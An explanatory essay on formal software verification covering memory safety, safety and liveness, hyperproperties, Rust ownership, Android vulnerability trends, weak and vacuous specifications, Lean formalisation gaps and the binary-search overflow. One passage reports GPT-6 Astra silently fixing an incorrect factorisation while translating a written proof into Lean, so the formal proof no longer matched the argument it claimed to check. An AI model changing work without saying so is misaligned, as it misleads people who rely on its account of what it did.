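*Memory safety* means that every read and write stays inside the object that the pointer or index was meant to reach, such as a variable or an array, and that the program has allocated that object and not yet freed it. If binary search started with hi = length(a) instead of length(a) − 1, a search for 20 in the array 2, 5, 8, 12, 16 would read position 5, just past the end. A C program would carry on with whatever value was there. Stray writes are worse, because an attacker can sometimes use them to take over the program.

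A program is free of *arithmetic errors* if every operation has a defined result that fits in the space reserved for it. This rules out division by zero and overflow. The other common categories concern threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time. In a *data race*, two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing forces one access to come before the other. If two threads each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5, both may read 5 and write 6, so one addition is lost. In a *deadlock*, each thread in a group waits for another in the group. For example, one thread may hold lock A and wait for lock B while another holds B and waits for A.

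Unlike the properties above, which are defined the same way for any program, *full functional correctness* depends on a program's own specification. It means that for every permitted input, the program stops with the result its specification requires. A search function that always returns −1 without looking at the array has no memory errors, overflows, races or deadlocks, but its result is wrong whenever the item is in the array. A proof that C code is functionally correct normally has to establish memory safety as well, since a stray write could change any variable the proof relies on.

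The categories overlap because some are defined by the mistake and others by its effect. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) lists three of the 85 flaws that Google fixed in Android in December 2026. A logic error in a video decoder could write outside memory bounds, a race condition in the component that carriers use for voice could corrupt memory, and an integer overflow could let a nearby attacker run code. A proof of memory safety would have ruled out the decoder's out-of-bounds write, whatever mistake caused it, but a proof that no integer overflows would not have.

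Most bugs belong to none of the general categories. According to a lecture at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, most bugs in most programs don't show up as crashes, so a check limited to facts true of all programs can't detect them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. A verifier can't check those rules until someone states them explicitly.

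### Safety and liveness

Cutting across these categories is a division by how a violation comes to light. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its final state forever. A property is a set of such runs. With σ for an infinite run, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite run and β for any infinite continuation, their definitions are:

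A property P is a *safety* property if every sequence σ not in P has a finite prefix σᵢ such that σᵢβ is not in P for any continuation β.

P is a *liveness* property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of a run. For example, "the traffic light never shows green and red together" is a safety property, and a single moment with both lamps on refutes it. "After red, green eventually comes" is a liveness property. A tester can't refute it by waiting, even for an hour, since green may still come. A model checker can refute it by finding a loop of states that the controller can repeat forever without reaching green. If the engineer instead writes "green comes within two minutes", the claim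 becomes a safety property, because any violation is observable once the two minutes are up.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For a given property P, a run is beyond repair once no continuation of it could be in P. The safety part requires that the run never gets beyond repair. The liveness part requires that the run either is in P or gets beyond repair at some point. This is a liveness property because any finite stretch of a run either can still continue into a run in P or is already beyond repair. A run that satisfies both parts never gets beyond repair, so it must be in P.

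For binary search, total correctness consists of partial correctness, a safety property, and termination, a liveness property. The earlier proof handled the two separately. Alpern and Schneider describe the same division in general, where proofs of safety use invariants and proofs of liveness use a quantity that cannot decrease forever.

### Secrets and pairs of runs

Some requirements are not properties of runs at all. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and prints a public one, and people who see only the printed bit must learn nothing about the secret. Here are two runs that differ in their input only by the secret:

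| | Secret | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neither run is wrong on its own. A program that always prints 0 leaks nothing and can produce run 1, and a program that always prints 1 leaks nothing and can produce run 2. Any set of permitted runs that allows both programs must therefore contain both runs, so it also allows the program that prints the secret, which has no other runs. Comparing the two runs reveals the leak, because they have the same public input but different public outputs.

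Computer scientists call the requirement *non-interference*. In the version by Goguen and Meseguer from 1982, commands from users with high clearance must have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave the name *hyperproperty* to any requirement on a system's whole set of runs. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is another example, since one slow run is acceptable or not depending on how fast the others are. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes a form of the secrecy requirement for pairs of runs, π and π′, in one line:

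∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here l is the public input, o is the public output and G means "at every step". If two runs have the same public input, their public outputs must agree throughout.

A program can lose hyperproperties during ordinary development. Programmers often begin with a loose description that leaves some choices open, then narrow it down. The finished program has a subset of the runs that the description permitted, so any property true of all the original runs still holds. Clarkson and Schneider give an example in which secrecy is lost. A system that prints 0, 1 or the secret bit, choosing unpredictably, has the same possible outputs whatever the secret is. An implementation that always prints the secret bit makes only choices that the description permits, but it reveals the secret.

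Existing tools can still prove many hyperproperties through self-composition, which *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* applies to designs of industrial systems. For the printed bit, the verifier would build a larger system from two copies of the program and give both the same public input but possibly different secrets. "The two copies always print the same bit" is then an ordinary safety property of the larger system, which the verifier can prove with an invariant.

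### Types and ownership

The type checker in a compiler is a verifier that most programmers use every day. It assigns each expression a type, such as whole number or text, and works out the type of a large expression from its parts without running anything. If a function takes a whole number and returns text, the checker accepts a call with the number 3 and rejects an attempt to divide the result by 2. The check doesn't depend on which number the caller passes in, so one check covers them all, much as an interval stood for many values in abstract interpretation. If the type system is sound, no program the compiler accepts applies an operation to the wrong kind of data.

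Ordinary types don't record whether the memory behind a pointer is still allocated. Java handles this while the program runs, with a garbage collector that frees an object only when nothing can reach it any more. C and C++ leave it to the programmer. Rust, a language for the same low-level work as C and C++, has the compiler enforce rules of ownership:

- Each value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of use.
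- Handing a value to another variable or function moves the ownership, and the old variable is then unusable. (Simple values such as numbers are copied instead.)
- Other code may borrow a value through a reference, but no reference may outlive the value.
- At any moment a value may have many read-only references or a single reference that permits changes, but not both.

Because there is a single owner, the program never frees the same memory twice. Because references can't outlive their values, it never uses memory after freeing it. The rule about changes, together with restrictions on what threads may share, excludes data races, since a race needs a write alongside another access. The same rule catches mistakes in programs with only one thread:

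```
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);                  // the compiler rejects this line
println!("{}", first);
```

The third line adds a value to the list. If the list has no room left, the program would move it to a larger block of memory and free the old block, leaving `first` pointing into freed memory. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program, but Rust's compiler rejects this one because adding a value requires a reference that permits changes, and Rust doesn't allow one while `first` is still in use.

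The Rust compiler also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that directly borrows positions 0 and 1 of the same list at the same time in order to change both. It can't work out every array index in advance, so a Rust program checks indices as it runs and normally stops with an error if one is out of range. Stopping this way counts as memory-safe, but it can still be dangerous if the program is steering a vehicle.

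Some code can't pass the Rust compiler's checks, such as code that drives hardware or calls a C library. Rust lets programmers put such code in a block marked "unsafe", where they may use raw pointers that the compiler does not check. The guarantee that every program the compiler accepts is memory-safe then depends on the assumption that each unsafe block follows the rules. A mistake in one block can corrupt memory that safe code elsewhere depends on, but reviewers know which blocks to examine, which they wouldn't in C.

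About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). One of these blocks nearly caused Android's first memory-safety vulnerability in Rust, an overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator had also surrounded the affected memory with pages that the program may not access, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silent corruption, and an attacker could not have exploited it.

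### Vulnerabilities in Android

Google has been writing more and more of Android's new code in Rust instead of C and C++, which makes Android the best-known large trial of a language guarantee. According to earlier Google figures reported by the security company ThreatDown, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years, and their number fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Vander Stoep puts the share for 2025 below 20% for the first time, counting C, C++, Rust, Java and Kotlin code from both Google and outside projects. He published that figure in November, but expected it to change little by the end of the year because of Android's 90-day window for patches.

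A falling share is weak evidence on its own, because the share also falls when people report more flaws of other kinds. The drop in the yearly number is stronger evidence. Monthly totals vary too much to help. The number of fixes rose from 25 to 216 in a single month (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026; The Hacker News, *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE*, 2026).

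Rust is only one reason for the decline. ThreatDown reports that the amount of memory-unsafe code in Android was still growing at the time. Google's explanation is that old code gets safer as people find and fix its flaws, so the total number of flaws falls once most new code is in a memory-safe language, which can be Java or Kotlin as well as Rust. Part of the decline therefore comes from fixes to old C and C++ code.

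Vander Stoep also compares Rust with C and C++. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust and one potential memory-safety vulnerability, the near-miss in CrabbyAVIF, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One case is very little to base a rate on, but if such flaws turn up independently, the 95% confidence interval for Rust extends only to about 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

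So chance can't explain the gap, though other differences may account for some of it. People have had many more years to find flaws in the old code, nobody assigned components to languages at random, and Vander Stoep does not compare Rust with C++ code of the same age and purpose. Still, it is hard to see how age and choice of component could produce a factor of several hundred. Google also found almost exactly what we would expect from the ownership rules, with hardly any memory errors and the one known case in an unsafe block. It is therefore fairly clear that the ownership rules caused the reduction, though its size is uncertain.

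His comparison of everyday development is better designed, because it covers only changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. Google withdraws medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Developers withdraw changes for many reasons, so Rust may be reducing other kinds of error as well, but teams could also be choosing Rust for easier or newer parts of the system. In either case, the compiler does not guarantee the absence of those other errors.

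### What a memory-safe program can still get wrong

An older version of Rust's library for regular expressions (patterns for searching text) returned a wrong match. The pattern `.abb|b` means "any character followed by abb, or else b", so its first match in `zabb` should be the whole text, but the library returned only `b`. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) wrote a fuzzer that found this bug and another, though he admits that it is easier to find a bug one already knows about. He recommends comparing a program's results with known right answers, which a general definition of a crash or memory error can't supply. In *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs*, Drescher (2026) sees attention shifting to bugs like these as languages such as Rust spread.

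Safe Rust also permits some flaws because they don't break its ownership rules. A loop can add to a list until the machine runs out of memory, and two threads can wait forever for each other's locks. In a normal release build, a sum that overflows silently wraps round to a wrong number.

Even a flaw that looks like a memory error can fall outside the definition. Suppose a server keeps all its users' messages in one large array and refers to each by its position. A user deletes message 7, and the server gives position 7 to somebody else's message. Part of the program still holds the number 7, so it shows the new message to the old user. This is essentially use after free, but the compiler accepts the program because the array was never freed and every read falls inside it.

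Non-interference has the same weakness. Suppose a program does a long calculation when the secret bit is 1, skips it when the bit is 0, and prints 0 either way. If o contains only what the program prints, the program satisfies Finkbeiner's formula, but anyone who times it can learn the secret bit. To exclude this leak, o has to include the running time, and models of hardware often leave timing out.

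Some requirements have no formal definition to verify against. Galois gives the example of a neural network in a car that must not mistake a stop sign for a tree. The input is a grid of pixel values and the output is a label, so a specification would have to define which grids show a stop sign. Engineers use machine learning for this task because they can't write that definition. They can define robustness, which Finkbeiner counts among the hyperproperties, for instance by requiring that two nearly identical images get the same label. But robustness doesn't guarantee correct labels, since a network that labels every image a tree also meets that requirement.

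Usability is also hard to define, because it depends on people as well as the device. The maker of a hospital drug pump can prove that the stop button works on every screen, or that "cancel" restores the previous dose, for every possible sequence of key presses. But a proof about the software can't show whether a tired nurse will find the stop button in time. The maker has to watch nurses use the pump to learn that.

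## Whether the specification says what is wanted

A proof can connect a program to its specification because both are formal. The requirement is informal, so nobody can prove that the specification matches it. Somebody has to judge whether it does, and it is easy to leave something out of the specification even when everybody understands the task.

### Sorting a list

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers into ascending order, and writes this specification:

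For every list x, the function stops and returns a list y in which no value is greater than the one after it.

Suppose the specification for a function that sorts a list x requires only that the output y be in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no values out of order. So does a function that returns 1, 2, 3 for every input. The specification does not require y to be related to x.

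The programmer might add that y must contain the same values as x. Given 3, 1, 3, the function could then return 1, 3, which contains the same values but has lost one of the 3s. The specification needs to require that y is a *permutation* of x, meaning that every value occurs in y exactly as often as in x.

Together, the two conditions allow only one output for each list. The smallest value must come first, repeated as many times as it occurs in x, then the next smallest, and so on. All programs that satisfy the specification therefore return the same results, whichever sorting method they use.

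The specification still puts no limit on the running time. A program could try every ordering of the list until it found an ascending one. For 20 different numbers there are 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, and trying them all would take 77 years at a billion a second. The function may also overwrite the original list, even if another part of the program still needs it. A shop that keeps its orders by date and then sorts them by customer may expect each customer's orders to stay in date order, but the two conditions allow them in any sequence. All of these requirements are easy to write down once somebody has thought of them.

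### Vacuous proofs

Verifiers usually divide a function's specification into a *precondition*, which is assumed to be true of its input, and a *postcondition*, which must be true of its result. A *vacuous proof* is a valid proof of a statement that constrains the system little or not at all.

If a function has no postcondition, the verifier checks only general properties, such as that the function stops and never reads outside an array. A postcondition that is always true adds nothing to these checks. For example, "the result is at least 0" is always true if the result has an unsigned type, which has no negative values.

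A precondition that no input satisfies is harder to notice, because the postcondition can look right. *VerusEval* (2026) points out that every program meets such a specification, since there is no permitted input on which it could fail.

This can happen by accident. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test of Kimina, an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of proofs written in it by people or AI systems. The testers gave Kimina the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition never holds. This makes the translated statement true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

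Comparing a formal statement with the original text can also miss contradictory assumptions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics. The statement passed a faithfulness check that translated it back into ordinary language, but a later review of the proof found that two of the statement's assumptions could not both be true.

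Vacuity can also depend on the model. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), the term comes from work on model checking by Beer and colleagues in 2001, who noticed that a formula can pass because its "if" part is never true. For example, "If a pedestrian presses the button, the light turns red within a minute" holds in any model of a traffic light in which nobody presses the button.

### Programs verified against almost nothing

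Language models now write specifications as well as programs. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues measured how much an accepted proof means in such cases in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026). They reproduced a published method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming exercises in the HumanEval collection.

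Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 attempts, or 99.1%. Vempaty and colleagues then checked the accepted programs for a postcondition that used a predicate or function defined in the specification, such as a predicate for "this is the largest number in the list". Only 1.9% had one, another 3.4% had some other postcondition, and 94.7% had no postcondition.

The prompt probably explains much of this. Its example program, copied from the original method, has no postcondition. Instead, it lists the expected results for a few inputs, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. For most of the programs, Dafny had therefore established only the general properties. Most still passed HumanEval's own tests (1,519), but only 1,270 passed a stricter set, so at least 355 of the programs Dafny had accepted failed one or more of the stricter tests.

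The 1.9% figure exaggerates the problem because it leaves out postconditions such as "the result is 2 × x", which determine the result completely but refer to no predicate. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty, and that a predicate which is always true would pass their check. The 94.7% without any postcondition is firmer evidence. It comes from one model and one style of prompt, though the share was still about 90% on two other collections of Python exercises.

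Their second experiment used their own pipeline, which rejects any component whose postconditions lack such a reference and produces programs in Rust. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one collection of exercises, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on another. A weak predicate can cause such failures. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the predicate accepts any result that is at least 0, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification. Vempaty and colleagues do not attribute every failure to the specification, because an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or in the tests, could cause the same result.

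### Theorems and their Lean versions

Mathematicians who use Lean have the same difficulty. Their requirement is the theorem as the paper words it, and their specification is the formal statement. Lean checks the proof against the formal statement but can't check whether that statement matches what the paper's authors meant.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

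∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

A user can state in Lean that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A false statement does little harm, since no proof of it will pass. A mistake that leaves the statement true but easier to prove is worse. If the writer had excluded zero but typed n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3 in Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement would cover only a case that Fermat proved, and Lean would accept a proof of that case.

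Gaps between a paper and its code are not rare. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems that come with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that it proves the main result.

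An expert can usually compare a formal statement with a paper quickly if its definitions are already in Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed mathematics library. Otherwise the expert has to check the definitions too. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate of them, and considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't rule out errors that make the theorem weaker. A theorem that every finite simple group is on a certain list would still be true if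 the list were too long.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, ask whether a Lean proof shows that the written proof beside it is right. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model silently used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

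Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. To control m derivatives of one function, a lemma in the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean code uses m + 5. A later bound on the pressure also differs in form and in how it is proved. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. But the code does not confirm the written proof, and this matters to anyone who wants to learn from the argument or reuse the paper's stronger lemma.

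They also argue that no AI system can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n, y = 0 is always a solution, so no such n exists and r is undefined. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the statement as proved. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether such an n exists.

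As with termination, this does not rule out an answer in a particular case, and a mathematician with a single textbook can usually find out whether n exists. The practical danger is that the default value lets a translation go through when nobody has checked that n exists.

### Running the specification

People can test a specification even though they cannot prove that it matches the requirement. One way is to give it results that are known to be right or wrong and see which ones it accepts. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, built a collection of 189 programming tasks in Lean with tests of this kind. One task is to remove the value at a given position from an array. If the array is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the position is 2, counting from 0, the right result is 1, 2, 4, 5. The postcondition has three parts, and the tests include a wrong result for each:

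| Wrong result | Part of the postcondition that rejects it |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | The array gets shorter by exactly one |
| 2, 2, 4, 5 | Values before the position stay the same |
| 1, 2, 4, 4 | Values after the position move one place to the left |

If the specification omits one of the parts, it will accept the corresponding wrong result. Inputs can test the precondition in the same way. For an array of length 5, the position must be less than 5. A precondition that requires it to be less than 4 wrongly excludes the last position, and one that requires it to be less than 6 wrongly permits position 5, which does not exist.

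*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) did this on a larger scale, with 1,006 problems from programming competitions and a median of 2,610 wrong results per problem. The wrong results came from flawed versions of correct programs and from altering correct results directly. Experts had already reviewed the specifications, but the tests exposed 60 postconditions that accepted wrong results. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list. The function should return −1 twice if the value is absent, but the postcondition also accepted −9 and −8.

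The two groups use "sound" in opposite senses. Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs, while Xie and colleagues call it sound if it accepts all correct programs. The terms "too weak" (accepts some incorrect programs) and "too strong" (rejects some correct programs) avoid the confusion.

Vempaty and colleagues ran the checks from *VeriContest* on the 1,316 programs from their own pipeline that Dafny had verified and that had also passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of these programs had a specification that passed the checks. By this measure, faulty specifications (781) were more common in that experiment than faulty programs (229).

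A computer can run a specification only if it can evaluate each condition. A condition that begins "for every whole number" may need infinitely many checks. Xie and colleagues converted 85% of their postconditions into runnable programs and reviewed the others by hand. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, rewrote 1,007 specifications from the same collection for a different verifier and could confirm only 658 with the tests. Some of the rest contained conditions the computer could not enumerate, and many of the test runs did not finish. An AI agent compared the remaining specifications with the originals, checking only a sample in some groups, and found no errors. A specification that passes every test may still accept a wrong result that nobody tried.

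### Changing the program

Another way to test the specification is to keep it unchanged, make a small deliberate change to the program, and verify the changed program, called a *mutant*. If the mutant also passes, either it behaves just like the original or the specification permits both behaviours.

The left-to-right scan, which provably meets the same specification as binary search, is such a mutant. For the target 7 in the array 4, 7, 7, 7, 9, binary search returns position 2 and the scan returns position 1, so the specification permits at least two answers.

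*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a precise measure. A specification with at least one permitted input is *strong* if it accepts exactly one output for each permitted input. It is *weak* if it accepts more than one output for at least one permitted input.

Their tool, DafnyCert, looks for evidence that others can recheck with Dafny. To show that a specification is weak, it finds a mutant that Dafny verifies and an input on which the mutant and the original give different results. To show that a specification is strong, it writes a small program that calls the function twice with the same input, and uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the function's specification, not its code, so a successful proof means that the specification alone determines the result.

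One function in the study computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition requires only that the answer be at least 0. DafnyCert replaced the function with one that always returns 0, and Dafny verified the replacement. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462.

Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 verified functions from two research collections and found that 3,323 had weak specifications. DafnyCert settled 91.3% of the cases automatically, and an AI agent found the evidence for nearly all the others. In one collection, a language model wrote the specifications, and the label "strong" meant only that the model had been told to write a strong one. Among that collection's single-function files, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled "strong" (70.2%) were weak. Human annotators labelled the other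 collection and were much more accurate, with 19 of their 185 "strong" specifications proving weak. Both collections consist of short exercises, so the percentages provide little evidence about industrial software.

A weak specification can still be right, since the caller of the binary search may not care which 7 it finds. "Return an empty list for every input" is a strong specification, but it is wrong for a sorting function. Silva and colleagues found one real case of this kind, in which the specification allowed only a single behaviour, and that behaviour was not the one in the task description.

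### Contradictions and sanity theorems

If a precondition contradicts itself, no input satisfies it, so mutants cannot expose the problem by behaving differently. An engineer can check for a contradiction by asking the verifier to prove something false, since anything follows from a contradiction. *KaPilot* (2026) describes an AI system that writes specifications for Rust code and adds the postcondition "false" to each one. If verification still succeeds, the specification is vacuous. Silva and colleagues use the same check and warn that it can miss contradictions, because the verifier may fail to find a proof that exists. Producing an input that satisfies the precondition is more reliable, and no such input exists for the translation with 3^x = 5.

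Whoever writes a specification can also prove consequences that it ought to have, known as sanity theorems. A specification of sorting should imply that 1, 2, 3 is the only acceptable result for the list 3, 1, 2. The version with only the ordering condition would fail because it also accepts the empty list. In the textbook example, a translator could demand a proof that n exists before using it. The Mathieu group M11, one of the exceptional groups in the classification, has 7,920 elements, so proving that its Lean definition describes a group of that size would rule out most mistakes in the definition.

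Silva and colleagues report that IronSpec, a 2024 tool that combines sanity checks with small changes to specifications, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. In every case, a wrong program could have passed verification. But a person has to think of each sanity check, and someone who forgot a requirement when writing the specification may well forget it again. *Vero* (2026), a collection of verification tasks in Lean, uses an automatic audit to show that each specification can be satisfied by some program. It still relies on manual review of every specification, because the audit cannot show that a specification is the right one.

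### Reading by experts

Only a reader who knows what people need is likely to notice a missing requirement, such as the shop's wish to keep orders by date. But experts are expensive, and they make mistakes, as the 60 faulty postconditions in *VeriContest* show. They also cannot easily keep up with the amount that AI systems now produce.

AI reviewers are not yet an adequate substitute. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 checked declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. A Lean user who read the results reported that no statement from one book was accurate, although Meta's paper counted 56% of that book's target statements as formalised. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, cite two studies with less extreme results.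 In one, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful. In the other, language models that judged specifications for Rust programs missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

### Who checks the specification?

A sceptic can object that verification only moves the problem from the program to the specification. The specification is also a formal text written by a fallible author, so somebody has to check it. If they check it against a second specification, somebody has to check that one too, and so on.

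The objection has become more pressing as proofs have become cheaper. When Xie and colleagues tested ten language models in 2026, the best one produced an acceptable proof on the first attempt for 13.82% of the problems and an acceptable specification for 57.16%. By October, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems that Serbanuta and colleagues derived from those problems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The two proof results are not directly comparable, because the agents worked in Lean and could try repeatedly. But finding a proof is no longer the main difficulty on these problems.

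A common reply to the objection is that a specification is shorter than the program and therefore easier to check. For small programs, the difference can be slight. The median in *VERINA* is 4 lines of specification for 9 lines of code, and in *VeriContest* it is 26 for 33. The longest specification in *VERINA* has 62 lines, while the longest program has 38. The reply is much stronger for large proofs. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but a reader can check the statement in a minute. Axiom's classification theorem depends on 5,600 lines of definitions, but these are only about 2% of the Lean code that the file with the statement relies on.

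A specification gives people a second description of what they want, which they can test and compare with the program. A mistake in the program passes verification only if the specification allows the same mistake. Two people working separately from the requirement may misunderstand it in the same way, but they are unlikely to make the same slip. This protection weakens if one person writes both the program and the specification, and it can disappear if that person derives the specification from the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) therefore treats the requirement as the only standard for correct behaviour. When a language model is given both the requirement and a program that may be wrong, it should write a specification that a wrong program fails. If it copies the program's behaviour instead, the bug passes verification.

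The regress ends when a person decides whether a particular result is acceptable. Most people who cannot read a formal specification of sorting can still see that an empty list is the wrong result for sorting 3, 1, 2. This answer to the regress is much weaker when people cannot agree on which results are acceptable, as with a requirement that an AI system do no harm, because they have no agreed examples to test the specification against.

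## What the proof assumes about the machine and its surroundings

Even with the right specification, the guarantee applies to a running program only if the model allows everything the real system does and the assumptions hold wherever people use the system. The binary search proved correct earlier does not meet these conditions on an ordinary computer.

### A proved program that overflowed

The earlier proof let lo and hi be whole numbers of any size. Many programs store them in 32 bits, which leaves room for values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. In Java, a sum just above that range wraps round, which means that the machine subtracts 2^32, or 4,294,967,296. Suppose a search has narrowed a huge array down to lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000. The sum should be 3,500,000,000, but the machine computes

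3,500,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −794,967,296

and half of that is −397,483,648. The program then tries to read the array at a negative position. In Java it stops with an error, and in C the consequences are unpredictable.

Jon Bentley discussed how to write correct programs in a December 1983 column in *Communications of the ACM*, and his book *Programming Pearls* contains a binary search that he both proved correct and tested. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that the program nevertheless has this overflow bug. Bloch's own version for Java's standard library had the same bug, and about nine years passed before it broke somebody's program.

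Bentley explained that the faulty line sets the midpoint to the average of the two bounds, rounded down. That is true for whole numbers of any size, and the solver query shown earlier assumed this in its second line. A solver set to use 32-bit arithmetic instead could return the values above as a counterexample. The overflow needs an array of more than about a billion entries. Bloch says such arrays were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. As arrays grew, an unwritten assumption became false even though the program had not changed.

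The usual repair is to compute the midpoint as

lo + (hi − lo) / 2

Since lo is at least 0 and at most hi, hi − lo is between 0 and hi, and adding half of it to lo gives at most hi, so every step stays within the 32-bit range. In the example, the midpoint is 1,500,000,000 + 250,000,000 = 1,750,000,000. The program's other two calculations are also safe, because mid + 1 is at most the length of the array and mid − 1 is at least −1. With these checks, the earlier proof also covers 32-bit integers, provided the array's length fits in 32 bits. A programmer could instead keep the original code and add the assumption that the array has at most 2^30 entries. That theorem would also be true, but every caller would have to respect the limit.

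Bloch's first repair for C had a similar fault, because it relied on an overflowing sum of two signed numbers, which the C standard leaves undefined. He corrected the line in 2008 after an engineer at Nokia pointed this out. Bloch concludes that programmers must test as well as prove. Bentley had tested his program, though, and no test on an array that fitted into a computer of the time could have exposed the bug, whereas a proof that used 32-bit integers would have exposed it.

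### Axioms and hypotheses

A written assumption can also hide a fault. Succinct's SP1 Hypercube runs a program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the run was correct, so that other people need not repeat it. Engineers call such a system a zkVM. A zkVM records every step of the run and certifies that the record satisfies a fixed set of equations (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). The certificate is therefore reliable only if the equations describe the processor correctly. SP1's processor follows RISC-V, an open standard for machine instructions.

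In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the firm Nethermind had verified the equations for 62 RISC-V instructions in Lean. Each theorem covers a single step. If the equations accept the step, it changes the machine's state exactly as the official RISC-V model requires. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines the theorem for JALR, an instruction that jumps to a computed address.

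Under RISC-V, the processor finds the target of the jump by adding a constant to the value in a register, then setting the lowest bit of the sum to zero. If the register holds 1000 and the constant is 1, the sum is 1001 and the target is 1000. SP1's instructions start at multiples of 4, so this jump is valid. But SP1's designers had left out the step that sets the lowest bit to zero, and their equations required the sum to be divisible by 4. Since 1001 is not, SP1 could not certify a correct program that made this jump. In testing, the part that produces the certificate crashed.

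The JALR theorem applied only when the sum was divisible by 4, a condition called its *hypothesis*. The lowest bit of such a number is already zero, so the faulty circuit matches the standard even though it doesn't clear that bit. The hypothesis excluded every input on which the missing step made a difference, so the theorem was true and Lean correctly accepted its proof.

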